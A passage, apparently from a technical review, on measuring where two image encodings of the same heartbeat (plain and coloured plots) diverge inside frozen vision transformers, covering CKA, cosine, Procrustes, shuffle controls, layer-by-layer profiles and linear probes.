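### Directions with high variance count most

Even without outliers, CKA gives most weight to the directions in which the items vary most. A principal component that both encodings share contributes the product of its variances in the two encodings, so a component with 100 times the variance of another in both encodings counts 10,000 times as much.

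Suppose the model's vectors vary mainly with heart rate, with a variance of 100 along that direction and 1 along each of 25 others. If the two encodings agree on heart rate and are unrelated in everything else, CKA over many heartbeats is 10,000/10,025, or 0.998. One of those 25 directions could encode the QT interval, and CKA would be this high even though the two encodings are unrelated along it.

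CKA can be insensitive to the loss of information that a task needs. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) removed principal components from the last layer of BERT, a pretrained language model, starting with the smallest. They had to remove 97% of the components before the CKA distance (one minus CKA) from the original layer exceeded the distance between copies of BERT trained from different random starting weights. By then, a linear probe's accuracy at classifying sentence sentiment had dropped from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%.

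Orthogonal Procrustes rotates one table to fit the other and measures the remaining distance. It detected the loss earlier, at about 85% of the components and a probe accuracy of 70%. It weights a shared component by its variance rather than its variance squared, so the corresponding similarity score in the heart-rate example would be 100/125, or 0.80.

In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) adjusted random noise until it scored close to 1 against recordings from monkeys' brains. In one dataset, the monkeys' task was to attend to either colour or motion, and a decoder identified which one less accurately from noise with a CKA near 1 than from the real recordings. The score needed for good decoding also varied between measures and between datasets, so there is no general threshold for a high CKA.

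### A shared mean pushes raw cosine towards 1

Raw cosine can be close to 1 just because all the vectors share a large part, as the previous section showed. If the shared part is L times as long as the individual parts, and the individual parts are unrelated, the cosine between any two vectors is about L²/(L² + 1), which is 0.80 for L = 2. A high cosine between a heartbeat's two drawings would then not be evidence that their vectors share anything specific to that heartbeat, because drawings of different heartbeats would score about the same.

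Transformers often have such a shared part. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) compares random vectors with the layers of transformers for several kinds of data, and finds average cosines in the transformers that random vectors would be very unlikely to reach. (For random vectors with 768 entries, 95% of cosines are below about 0.06.)

A few vector entries may be responsible for misleading cosine scores. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) splits the cosine into each entry's contribution and finds that a few "rogue" dimensions dominate it in language models. In a speech model, *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech* (2025) reports that the entry with the highest mean exceeds the next one by several orders of magnitude at every layer after the input.

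A rogue dimension, whose entry is far larger than the others, can dominate Pearson correlation as well as cosine similarity, because subtracting the average of 768 entries barely changes one huge entry. Centring each encoding separately removes the part its signals share, but a rogue dimension that also varies strongly between signals can still dominate the centred cosine. If such a dimension appears in the middle layers and fades near the end, the layer-by-layer cosine may rise and fall with it.

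### Testing the measures against known answers

Testing a similarity measure requires pairs of representations whose similarity is already known. Ding and colleagues used differences in behaviour as the standard. If one representation supports a much more accurate probe than another, or belongs to a model that copes much better with unfamiliar data, a good measure should rate the two as very different. Across 30,480 examples from language models and convolutional image models, orthogonal Procrustes did consistently well, while CKA and measures based on canonical correlation each had clear weaknesses. On one set of examples involving unfamiliar data, no measure did significantly better than chance.

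*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025) is a larger benchmark, with 24 measures, 14 network architectures and seven datasets of graphs, text and images. Two of its six tests check whether similarity tracks differences in the accuracy or the individual outputs of models trained from different random seeds. Three check whether a measure can separate groups of models trained differently: with correct or random labels, with or without a misleading shortcut in the data, and with more or less distortion of the training inputs. The last checks whether neighbouring layers score as more similar than distant ones.

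No measure ranked first in every domain. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity, which measures the overlap between an item's nearest neighbours in the two representations, ranked first for vision. But on ResNet18, a small convolutional network, its scores correlated less strongly with the distance between layers than CKA's did (0.55 versus 0.87). All 24 measures also tracked output differences poorly on that network, with a highest correlation of 0.45.

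ReSi included two vision transformers fine-tuned from pretrained weights. But its tests give different models the same images, and all except the layer test use only the last hidden layer. ReSi's rankings are a reason to report a neighbour-based score alongside CKA, but nobody has shown that they hold for one frozen model given two encodings.

### Controls for a layer profile

Since no measure is reliable on its own, a profile needs reference levels. The lowest is the score for mismatched signals. A researcher shuffles the rows of Y, so that each heartbeat's vector under A meets a different heartbeat's vector under B, and recomputes the score. *Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts* (2026) does this 1,000 times and reports the mean and standard deviation, along with

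p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the true pairing) / (1,000 + 1)

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, turn the shuffles into a calibrated score. They find the value τ that only about 5% of shuffles exceed, then compute

calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

Calibration keeps perfect similarity at 1 and sets chance-level similarity to 0. One study applied it to the claim that vision and language models become more alike as they improve, taking the highest score over all pairs of layers for each pair of models. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For the overlap of nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85.

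Shi and colleagues argue that the drop in CKA can come from calibrating a maximum over layers, because the layers with the highest participation ratios set the threshold. In one family of language models, this calibration changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. At a fixed layer, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families they tested, provided they first clipped extreme values. In another family, leaving out the clipping changed the trend at middle depth from 0.70 to −1.00.

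Calibration can also reverse the direction of a layer profile. Suppose CKA rises from 0.80 at layer 10 to 0.85 at layer 12, while the floor, τ, rises from 0.20 to 0.50. The calibrated score then falls from 0.75 to 0.70. A study should therefore show the raw scores and the floor as well as the calibrated curve. Debiased CKA is less affected because its average chance level is zero at every layer. In tests by Shi and colleagues, calibration moved its trends by at most 0.06.

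A similarity score can also be compared with a ceiling, the score to expect when nothing important differs. Giving a frozen model the same image twice always yields 1, so the repeat has to include some harmless variation. A researcher could draw the plain trace with two line widths, or average each person's odd-numbered and even-numbered beats separately and draw both averages in the same way. Chun and colleagues similarly compare brain recordings within one animal and between animals, and judge models against those scores. If two line widths score 0.85 at some layer and the plain and coloured drawings score 0.80, adding colour changes the representation only a little more than thickening the line does.

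A random-weight baseline repeats the comparison in the same network with untrained weights. Two drawings that share most of their pixels will have similar vectors in almost any network, and the running sum can carry that similarity to the last layer. Davari and colleagues found fairly high CKA between the early layers of a trained convolutional network and an untrained one, although the two networks' filters looked nothing alike. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) notes that untrained networks often predict brain responses well above chance, though usually less well than trained ones. If several untrained vision transformers give the same profile as the pretrained model, the drawings and the architecture are enough to explain that profile.

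All these controls can fail if the researcher treats beats from one person as independent. Suppose 990 beats come from 22 people, 45 each, and all of a person's beats have the same vector within each encoding. If these vectors are random, with 768 entries, and unrelated between the two encodings, CKA is still about 0.97 because each encoding has only 22 distinct vectors. Debiasing leaves it at about 0.97, since it removes each beat's product with itself but keeps its products with the person's 44 other beats. Shuffling individual beats would put the floor at about 0.02, making 0.97 look like near-perfect agreement.

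Gröger and colleagues say that grouped data need restricted shuffles that preserve the grouping. Here that means keeping each person's beats together and shuffling whole people, which gives the correct floor of 0.97. Shuffling beats only within each person instead tests whether the encodings agree on anything beyond the person's identity. For data from machines, the groups are sensors rather than people.

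Error bars can also mislead. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) resampled photographs 500 times and found linear CKA stable with 10,000 images. A version of CKA that responds mainly to close neighbours still varied slightly more, even with 30,000 images. Resampling individual heartbeats in this way would make the profile look more certain than it is, because nearly every sample would contain the same people.

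Drawing people at random with replacement isn't ideal for CKA either. A draw of 22 would contain only about 14 different people on average, and the duplicates would bring back the products that debiasing removes. Leaving out one person at a time and recomputing the profile is safer. In the loose-electrode example, leaving out the affected recording would lower CKA from 0.96 to about 0.03. To support a claim that the profile turns in the last layers, the researcher should recompute the difference between those layers each time and check that its sign stays the same whoever is left out.

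## At what depth do the two encodings diverge?

Two plots of the same heartbeat are already different images, so strictly speaking they diverge at the input. Comparing them layer by layer can still show where the difference shrinks or grows. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for two plots of the same signal in a frozen vision transformer. The closest studies compare photographs with written words, or natural textures with synthetic versions of them. Others give a model the same input twice and change only what accompanies it.

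### What shape to expect

The similarity between the two encodings' patch averages may start low because the pixels differ, then rise if the model discards details such as line width and fill. It may fall again near the output, because the last layers of a model trained to classify photographs separate the categories it was trained on, and a thin black line and a rainbow-coloured hump could resemble different categories.

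*CLIPPO* (2022) reports a profile of the first kind, with similarity low and then high. It compares two transformers that process the same sentences, one as text tokens and the other as pictures of the text. Measured by CKA, all the layers were similar except the first two. But the two models were trained separately, so training may have produced the agreement, and a single frozen model might not show it.

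Hutchinson and colleagues suggest a mechanism that would instead widen the gap early. A thin dark trace on white looks very different from the pretraining photographs and may activate few of the network's early filters, while a coloured area is closer to what those filters learned to detect. They proposed this for ResNet-18, a convolutional network, and tested only accuracy and explanations, so the depth at which colour takes effect is still unknown.

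### How the running sum carries a difference forward

Write aₖ and bₖ for what block k adds to a heartbeat's running sum under encodings A and B, and δ₀ for the difference at the input. After block l, the difference is

δₗ = δ₀ + (a₁ − b₁) + (a₂ − b₂) + … + (aₗ − bₗ)

A low score at layer 9 may therefore come entirely from a difference that entered at block 2.

Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, computed CKA between every pair of layers in several vision transformers and convolutional networks. Early and late layers were much more alike in the transformers. To test whether carrying each block's input forward caused this, they trained transformers in which one block replaced its input instead of adding to it. The layers before that block then had little similarity to those after it. When the altered block was in the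 middle of the network, performance fell by 4%.

They also compared the length of each step's input vector with the length of the vector the step added to it. In the first half of a base-size model, the class token changed little relative to its length, while the patch tokens received large additions. The pattern reversed in the second half. A class-token profile and a patch-average profile of the same two drawings could therefore change direction at different depths, so a study should show both.

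Later work suggests that similarity is not always even across depth. *Multimodal Language Models See Better When They Look Shallower* (2025) sorts the 24 layers of a CLIP image model into three groups: 1 to 12, 13 to 20, and 21 to 24. It groups them by the absolute value of their cosine similarity, which would hide a change of sign. The grouping also depends on the images. In *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models*, De Paolis, Baroni and colleagues (2026) found two broad groups of layers in a 12-layer CLIP model when the images were photographs of objects. With simple black-and-white textures, the first layer differed from the others, which were nearly interchangeable. A black trace on a white background may be closer to the simple textures. If so, most of its processing would happen in the first few blocks, and this alone could explain a flat profile in the later ones.

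A small example shows how the running sum affects a profile. Suppose a heartbeat's vector is (2, 0) under both encodings after block 1. Block 2 adds (0, 2) under A and (0, −2) under B. Blocks 3 to 9 each add (1, 0) under both, and block 10 adds the same vectors as block 2.

| After block | Vector under A | Vector under B | Cosine | Change in cosine | Cosine between the two additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
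| 1 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | 1 | | |
| 2 | (2, 2) | (2, −2) | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | (3, 2) | (3, −2) | 0.38 | +0.38 | 1 |
| 9 | (9, 2) | (9, −2) | 0.91 | +0.02 | 1 |
| 10 | (9, 4) | (9, −4) | 0.67 | −0.24 | −1 |

The difference between the vectors stays at (0, 4) from block 2 to block 9, and the cosine rises from 0 to 0.91 only because their shared component grows. A rising cosine is therefore weak evidence that the model has discarded the difference in appearance. However, every attention and MLP step rescales its input first, so this growth makes the fixed difference a smaller share of what later blocks receive.

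One remedy is to plot the change in the score from each layer to the next. In the example, this correctly marks blocks 2 and 10 as where the encodings move apart. But the change at block 2 is four times as large as at block 10, although the two blocks did the same thing, and blocks 3 to 9 appear to bring the drawings together. With CKA, the change can also reflect a shift in the chance level between layers, so the researcher should compute it from debiased scores.

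The other remedy is to compare only what each block adds. For both encodings, the researcher subtracts the vectors entering a block from the vectors leaving it, then centres the two resulting tables separately and scores them as before. In the example, the score is −1 for blocks 2 and 10 and 1 for the blocks between them. The length of each addition should appear beside its score, because two tiny additions can differ completely and still barely affect the running sum.

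When one model processes both drawings, the researcher can also divide the final gap exactly among the blocks. With δ for the difference after the last block, block k's share is

(aₖ − bₖ) · δ / ‖δ‖²

The shares of all the blocks, plus the same quantity for δ₀, sum to 1. In the example, the final gap is (0, 8), and blocks 2 and 10 each account for half of it. A block with a negative share reduced the final gap.

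These calculations show where a difference enters the sum, but not which block causes it. Block 10 may add different vectors only because block 2 has already changed its inputs. Testing this requires replacing block 10's inputs and running the block again.

### The layer with the steepest fall

Some studies reduce a profile to one number, the layer where similarity drops most. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Can't They Remember?*, give such a rule in their study of audio language models, which answer questions about recorded conversations. They wanted to know why these models forget a background sound, such as rain, over a long dialogue. With sₗ for the CKA between two sets of trials at layer l, the estimated drop layer is

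drop layer = the l for which sₗ₊₁ − sₗ is lowest

The rule returns the last layer before the drop, so the block to examine is the next one. In the table above, the drop layer is 1 and the drop happens in block 2.

Xiao and colleagues use the rule only as a visual aid and say that it doesn't locate the drift they are studying. Their scores start near zero and climb steeply over the first few layers, and the rule usually picks one of those layers. They found the drift in layers 6 to 20, where trials in which the model failed after a long dialogue resembled successful short dialogues more than successful long ones. The difference in CKA was modest, between 0.054 and 0.067, and each comparison used at most 80 pairs of trials.

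The rule also always returns a layer, even when the similarity profile is almost flat. If similarity falls by about 0.03 at each of the last six layers, sampling noise determines which of them the rule returns. A more careful report would give the size of the fall and recompute the drop layer with each person left out in turn. It could also give the first layer at which the score drops below the ceiling for a harmless change, such as a thicker line.

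Comparing layers only at the same depth can also make a delay look like a divergence. Xiao and colleagues computed CKA between every layer in one set of trials and every layer in the other. In layers 20 to 28, a layer in one set best matched a layer at a different depth in the other. Suppose a model arranges heartbeats by QT interval at layer 8 when it receives coloured drawings and at layer 10 when it receives plain ones. The same-layer score would be low at layer 8, even though the model reaches the same arrangement in both cases. Comparing every pair of layers would reveal the match.

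### The same input in a different context

The clearest published profiles come from experiments that change something other than the image or sound. Their curves start at or near perfect similarity, unlike those for two drawings.

In *Steerable Visual Representations*, Ruthardt, Gaur and colleagues (2026) built SteerViT, which lets a text prompt influence a frozen vision transformer. They inserted small trainable attention layers into every other block to let the patch tokens take in information from the text. Each inserted layer adds its output, scaled by tanh(α), to the residual stream, where α is learned and starts at zero. They ran the original and steered models on the same photographs, prompting the steered model with the name of an object in each, and measured the cosine distance between the two models' vectors after every block.

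Where the steered vectors diverged from the originals depended on the pretrained model. With DINOv2, they stayed close until the final blocks and then moved away sharply. With MAE, which learned by reconstructing hidden patches of images, they drifted away slowly through all the layers. With SigLIP, which learned from images and their captions as CLIP did, they moved far away in the middle layers and came back towards the originals at the end.

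SigLIP's late recovery is misleading, because the text clearly affected the final vectors even though the average profile had moved back towards the unsteered model. In a separate test, the model had to find other photographs of the same kind of scene that contained a particular small object. Steering raised SigLIP's accuracy from 38.3% to 91.3%, so a small remaining difference in the right direction was enough to change which photographs it found.

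Two features of SteerViT limit what we can infer from it about encodings. It adds text information at half of its blocks, whereas a second drawing of a heartbeat enters only at the input. The learned gate values, α, also determine how much the text affects each layer, so a sharp late departure may reflect where training opened the gates. However, Ruthardt and colleagues found a related pattern in accuracy. For DINOv2, adding the text only after the last block was almost as accurate as steering the inner layers (93.3% against 96.0%), but for MAE it was much less accurate (41.0% against 74.9%).

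Most multimodal language models use a separate network to process audio before passing it to the language model. In *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026) studied two that don't, Gemma-4 12B (48 layers) and Inkling-Small (42 layers). They gave each model 1,000 speech recordings together with an unrelated text and a plain gradient image. Then they replaced the text with an instruction, the image with a photograph, or both, and computed CKA between the audio tokens before and after the change.

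In Gemma-4 12B, CKA stayed well above 0.9 until layer 12, then declined gradually to the last layer. When the accompanying caption changed, image tokens followed a similar course up to layer 12, but their similarity then fell rapidly. Harwath and colleagues conclude that the early layers process each kind of input largely on its own. A second experiment supports this. When they processed text, image and sound separately through the early layers and combined them afterwards, the models answered questions as accurately as before.

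In Inkling-Small, by contrast, the similarity of the audio tokens stayed very high, apart from a small dip at layer 14 and a large drop at the last layer. That final drop can't have changed the model's answers. The answers come from later tokens, which the audio tokens affect only through attention, and there is no attention after the last layer. Similarly, the patch tokens output by the final block of a standard vision transformer don't affect its prediction.

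### Different images with the same content

Experiments that change the image itself are closer to a comparison of encodings. In *Reading Between the Layers*, Karki, Vázquez and Kementchedjhieva (2026) gave frozen vision transformers photographs of objects and images of the objects' names written in various fonts, such as a photograph of a horse and the word "horse". They used versions of CLIP, DINO and MAE with about a billion parameters each, and measured every layer.

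In CLIP, photographs and words came to share a usable code only in the last 10% of the network's depth, where a classifier trained on one form and tested on the other began to improve noticeably. Classifiers trained and tested on the same form could recognise photographs from about 40% of the depth and words from about 60%. In DINO and MAE, transfer between the forms stayed near chance at every layer, although both models handled each form well on its own.

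For 90 object names, they also measured the cosine similarity of each photograph to its correct word and to an unrelated word that differed by one letter, such as "house" for a horse. In the early and middle layers of all three models, the cosines were similarly high for both words, so a high cosine there doesn't by itself show that a model has matched the photograph to its name. In CLIP's deepest layers, both cosines fell, but the one for the correct word fell less.

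Whether the two encodings appear to converge or diverge with depth therefore depends on the baseline. If a picture's cosine with the correct word falls from 0.80 to 0.50 in the last layers while its cosine with the wrong word falls from 0.80 to 0.30, the difference grows from 0 to 0.20, so the model has started to match picture and word by meaning. Without the second curve, the two would seem to diverge. For heartbeats, the mismatched pairs from the previous section provide this baseline.

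Two encodings of a signal can share nearly every measurement, which is much more than the category shared by a photograph and a word. De Paolis and colleagues used three algorithms to make synthetic versions of 5,640 texture photographs, keeping more of the content than a word does. The most elaborate version kept the colours and much of the look of the original. The intermediate version was grey but preserved many statistics of the pattern. The simplest was an arrangement of black and white squares that preserved a single statistic of neighbouring pixels.

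Frozen CLIP, DINOv2 and iGPT models processed all the versions. Each pair of versions was scored as one minus the information imbalance, averaged over both directions, so that 1 means the same nearest neighbours. In CLIP, the original and the two richer versions scored at least 0.9 with one another. The simplest version scored about 0.35 with the others, and random noise scored about 0. DINOv2 and iGPT showed the same pattern.

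The grey version's high score suggests that these models can preserve which textures are similar even without colour. The simplest version probably scored low because it contains so little of the original, which is also a concern for encodings such as the Markov transition field. But these scores come from each model's best-matching layers, so they show the greatest similarity reached, not the depth at which it arises or disappears.

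There is less evidence for colour alone. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding* (2026) reports an average cosine similarity of about 0.90 between CLIP's final vectors for an AI-generated picture and its grey copy, and 0.89 for human-made pictures. We would need the cosine between unrelated pictures to judge whether these values are high, and values measured only at the output can't show at what depth the encodings diverge. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) examines colour and grey images layer by layer, but it uses probes for an object's usual colour instead of a similarity score.

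Methods from work on corrupted images are also useful for comparing encodings. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compares clean and corrupted inputs at four evenly spaced layers of frozen encoders for geographical data, using CKA and the cosine similarity between each image's clean and corrupted representations. It also records the participation ratio, which can reveal that a representation has collapsed onto fewer directions. In a twelve-layer model, four evenly spaced measurements would be three blocks apart, so a study of where encodings diverge should record every layer.

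Sabour, Khasahmadi and Zhao (2026), in *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie*, describe each image by the path its averaged patch tokens take through the network. With h₀ for the input vector and h₁ to h_L for the vectors after the L blocks, they define

magnitude = (average length of the steps from hₗ to hₗ₊₁) / (distance from h₀ to h_L)

A twelve-step path has a magnitude of 1/12 if it is straight and 1/6 if it is twice as long as the straight line between its ends. Adding the same vector at every layer leaves the magnitude unchanged, so an input difference that the model only carries forward doesn't affect it. A second measure does the same with angles. In all the vision transformers and CLIP models tested, clean and corrupted images became easier to tell apart by the two measures as the corruption grew more severe.

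Both numbers summarise the whole path, so they don't show where the encodings diverge. Sabour and colleagues showed that correcting the path can help. They added small trainable parts to a frozen base-size vision transformer to move the vectors of corrupted images towards those of cleaner copies. One version, which also adjusted the strength of the correction during testing, raised accuracy on heavily corrupted photographs by 13.3 percentage points, to 74.9%. The training also directly rewarded matching the cleaner copy's output, so we can't attribute the gain to the inner layers alone.

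The chart comparison by Sooraj and colleagues is the closest in subject matter, but it used convolutional networks and averaged the CKA scores into one value per dataset, so it doesn't show how similarity varies with depth.

### How far the answer depends on the pretrained model

Pretrained vision transformers differ in what they keep, even for a simple property such as colour. In *Beyond Color Geometry*, Igali and Shamoi (2026) tested eleven frozen models on 330 standard colours, each drawn as a flat patch and as a shaded sphere. They used a form of RSA to compare the distances between colours inside each model with a description of human colour naming in which a colour can partly belong to several categories.

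Agreement with human colour naming fell towards the output in every model except the two MAE models. In CLIP and the other models trained with language, it started high and declined steadily through the layers, and it declined similarly in DINOv2. In the larger of the two models trained to classify photographs, agreement dropped sharply in the middle layers and stayed low, while in the base-size one it partly recovered.

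How the colours were drawn also affected some models more than others. At the output, the smaller CLIP model's correlation with human colour naming was 0.40 for flat patches and 0.56 for spheres. The large MAE model's correlation was 0.67 for both, while the large classification model's was lower for spheres (0.46) than for patches (0.51). These figures compare the model's output for each type of drawing with human judgments, so they don't directly measure how similar the two drawings are inside the model.

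Plain and coloured drawings of heartbeats would plausibly stay further apart in the late layers of MAE than in those of CLIP. But CLIP could still encode the colour even as its agreement with human colour naming falls. On natural photographs, probes decode the main object's colour most accurately from models trained with language, and the background colour most accurately from MAE. CLIP may attach colour to objects instead of representing it across the whole image. It is unknown whether CLIP would represent the coloured area under a heartbeat as an object.

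It is also hard to tell which feature of a pretrained model shapes its profile. Igali and Shamoi note that their models differ in training data, size, patch size and training method. Karki and colleagues controlled for some of this by choosing models of similar size trained on the same data, which makes training with language a more convincing explanation for CLIP's late convergence of pictures and words. But they also found measurable transfer between pictures and words in a seven-billion-parameter DINO model trained on more data without language supervision. A result from one frozen model may therefore not hold for a larger model of the same family, so a study of signal encodings should repeat its profile with several pretrained models before attributing the profile's shape to the encodings.

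## What do classifiers trained on each layer show?

A similarity score compares two representations as a whole. A researcher who cares about one property, such as the QT interval, can test whether a linear probe predicts it from a layer's vectors, and whether the same probe still works when the model receives the other drawing of the same signal. The results don't always agree with the similarity profile.

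### One probe, two tests

For a measurement such as the QT interval, the usual probe is a ridge regression. If heartbeat i has the vector xᵢ at some layer and the QT interval zᵢ, training finds the weights w and the constant b that minimise

Σ (zᵢ − w · xᵢ − b)² + α‖w‖²

The penalty α keeps the weights small, which matters when there are 768 weights and few heartbeats. For a label such as risky or safe, researchers usually use logistic regression instead.

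In the within-encoding test, the researcher trains the probe on drawings from one encoding and tests it on other people's heartbeats in the same encoding. In cross-encoding transfer, the researcher tests the same probe, without retraining, on drawings from the other encoding. Both encodings must pass through the same model so that they share coordinates. The test heartbeats must again come from new people. Otherwise the probe could do well on the second encoding only because it trained on the same people's heartbeats in the first.

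If the probe trained on A works on A, the two tests on B have four possible outcomes:

| | A probe trained on B works on B | A probe trained on B fails on B |
|---|---|---|
| **The probe trained on A works on B** | Both encodings share a direction for the property | The probe trained on B probably had too few or too noisy examples |
| **The probe trained on A fails on B** | B's vectors contain the property, but the probe from A relies on a different direction | B's vectors have lost the property, or contain it in a form that a linear probe can't use |

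The choice of score for the transfer also matters. Let t be each heartbeat's QT interval, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and let n and m be unrelated random numbers with the same mean and variance. Under encoding A the model's vectors are (t, n), so a well-fitted probe returns the first entry. R² is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the property's variance. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the mean, and negative for anything worse.

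| Vector under B | R² of a probe trained on B | Correlation after transfer from A | R² after transfer from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| (t, n) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (n, t) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| (−t, n) | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| (3t, n) | 1 | 1 | −3 |
| (t + 10, n) | 1 | 1 | −99 |
| (n, m) | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Transfer fails equally for (n, t) and (n, m), and only the probe trained on B shows that the QT interval is still present in (n, t). R² is −3 both when the model reverses the order of the heartbeats and when it spreads them out without changing their order, so distinguishing the two cases requires the correlation. A constant offset also makes R² very low while preserving the order, but centring each encoding separately before the transfer removes the offset.

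A failed transfer also doesn't prove that the encodings share no direction. Suppose the vectors are (t, t) under A and (t, −t) under B. Ridge regression on A splits the weight evenly, giving (½, ½), and this probe returns 0 for every heartbeat under B, even though the first entry equals t in both encodings. Training a probe on drawings from both encodings together would give the weights (1, 0), which work on each, so a careful study would include this pooled probe too.

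### The same scenes in two drawing styles

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, ran both tests on frozen vision transformers. Their benchmark, SVG-World, consists of computer-drawn scenes with four people and two animals. Twenty numbers vary across scenes: two position coordinates for each of the six figures, plus a facing direction and a skin tone for each person. The program can draw the same layout in two styles. The animals are a dolphin and a turtle in AquaWorld, and a brown horse and a white horse in WestWorld. Each style has 10,000 scenes.

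The main experiment used the base-size version of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. Kutluozen and colleagues averaged the patch tokens after the last block. They then used half of the scenes in one style to train a ridge probe for each of the 12 position coordinates. They tested the probes on the other half in the same style, and on the other style after subtracting each style's mean vector. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and true positions.

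| DINOv3 weights | Within a style | Across styles |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Random | 0.51 | 0.23 |

The pretrained model's vectors contain the positions in both styles, but the directions that probes learn in one style only partly carry over to the other. The share of variance that the predictions can explain after the best rescaling, which is the squared correlation, falls from about 83% to 42%, a larger drop than in the correlation itself. Without rescaling, R² was as low as −58.8 in the transfer tests because the vectors differ in scale between the styles.

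The gap in correlation between pretrained and random weights is 0.41 within a style and 0.42 across styles. Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that what pretraining adds carries over to a new style. In squared correlation, though, the gap shrinks from about 0.57 within a style to 0.37 across styles. The conclusion is most convincing for the animals, whose positions transferred at about 0.76 with pretrained weights and near zero with random ones.

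The probe that is most accurate within one style does not necessarily transfer best to another. The figures above use a fixed penalty strength, α. When the researchers instead chose α by cross-validation, the pretrained model's R² within a style rose from 0.82 to 0.93, but its correlation across styles fell from 0.65 to 0.57. A weaker penalty probably let the probes use small directions specific to one style.

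They repeated the tests on other models, again choosing α by cross-validation. DeiT is a vision transformer trained to classify photographs. Each cell gives the result with pretrained weights, then with random weights.

| Model and vector | R² within a style | Correlation across styles |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 base, patch average | 0.93 / 0.59 | 0.57 / 0.15 |
| DINOv3 base, class token | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
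| DINOv2 base, class token | 0.91 / 0.58 | 0.34 / 0.07 |
| CLIP base, class token | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.34 / 0.31 |
| DeiT base, class token | 0.89 / 0.55 | 0.26 / 0.02 |
| ResNet-50, average over positions | 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.27 / 0.46 |

Within a style, all the pretrained models score between 0.87 and 0.93, but their transfer correlations range from 0.26 to 0.57. Random weights are an important baseline because an untrained CLIP transfers almost as well as the trained one, and an untrained ResNet-50 transfers better. Transfer can also differ by direction, so a study should report both directions. For DINOv3's class token, the correlation was 0.38 in one direction between the styles and 0.53 in the other.

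All these probes in SVG-World use the output of the last block, so they don't compare layers. The paper's only block-by-block curve comes from an earlier set of faces drawn in a single style. On those faces, the pretrained model's advantage over random weights in predicting small features, such as eye spacing, grew gradually across the blocks.

### Why an accurate probe is weak evidence

An untrained ResNet-50 can locate the figures because a linear probe needs only a large enough supply of varied features. Kutluozen and colleagues make this precise with a result about random features. Suppose a network computes d random functions of the image, and k properties of the image are smooth enough for weighted sums of such functions to represent them. Then some linear probe has an expected squared error, averaged over random draws of the network, of at most

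k K² R² / d

where K bounds the size of each random function and R measures how complicated the properties are. (This R has nothing to do with R².) The bound halves each time the number of features doubles, although the network has learned nothing.

In a simulation with two properties, a random network reached an R² of nearly 1 with about 100 features. Real images are harder, and the untrained DINOv3 reached only 0.66 with 768 features. But a linear probe on the raw pixels of SVG-World, shrunk to 32 by 32, reached 0.995, higher than any pretrained model. So being able to predict position accurately from a layer's vectors is not evidence that the model has computed where the figures are. The same is true of heartbeats, because the end of the T wave is a position in the image.

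Their remedy is to report other scores beside probe accuracy, including reverse predictivity, which Muzellec and Kar introduced for comparing networks with brains. An ordinary probe predicts the properties from the vector. Reverse predictivity measures how well the properties z predict the vector f:

R²_rev = 1 − (mean of ‖f − Wz − μ‖²) / (mean of ‖f − f̄‖²)

where W and μ give the best linear prediction and f̄ is the mean vector. Suppose heartbeats vary equally and independently in 768 directions, one of which is the QT interval. An ordinary probe predicts the interval perfectly, but the interval explains only 1/768 of the variation in the vectors, so R²_rev is about 0.001.

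A property with such a low score hardly affects CKA either. If the model represented the QT interval along a different direction under encoding B, the transfer test would fail, but CKA would stay almost the same.

For the 12 positions in SVG-World, R²_rev was 0.28 for DINOv3's patch average and 0.18 for its class token, compared with 0.02 for random weights. These scores have a ceiling, because 12 properties can't explain more variance than the 12 largest principal components contain. For the class token in AquaWorld, the ceiling was 0.61 and the score was 0.21, or 35% of the ceiling, compared with 5% for random weights. Pretraining clearly increases the share of the representation's variance that the positions explain, but most of the variance has some other source.

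Reverse predictivity can be misleading when the images are simple. On 3D Shapes, whose images show single objects against plain backgrounds, it was 0.11 for the pretrained DINOv3, 0.67 for the untrained one and 0.84 for the raw pixels. The raw pixels scored high because position, size and colour account for most of the variation between images. A heartbeat on a white background is also a simple image, so an untrained network might score well there too.

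### Networks trained on different charts

Sooraj and colleagues compared chart types using both CKA and probes, with a separate convolutional network for each type. CKA between chart types was about 0.44 to 0.69 on FordB but about 0.89 to 0.98 on the Wine dataset. On GunPoint and Yoga, which fell in between, area and bar charts gave similar representations (0.86 to 0.96), while line and scatter charts diverged more (0.67 to 0.79). This is plausible, since area and bar charts both fill the space under the signal.

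Sooraj and colleagues report an accuracy of 50% for the best chart type on Wine, which has only two classes. Networks at chance accuracy could have similar representations for reasons unrelated to the signal. The high CKA is therefore poor evidence that the networks found the same structure in every chart, although Sooraj and colleagues treat Wine as a case where the chart type makes little difference.

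The classifiers trained on each layer showed the clearest contrast on the Yoga dataset. Accuracy was 0.99 to 1.00 within a chart type and 0.55 to 0.76 across chart types, where guessing would give about 0.5. On ECG5000, a heartbeat dataset, accuracy across chart types was 0.64 to 0.94. The Yoga result is hard to reconcile with the 49.8% accuracy that the paper reports elsewhere for the best chart type on that dataset.

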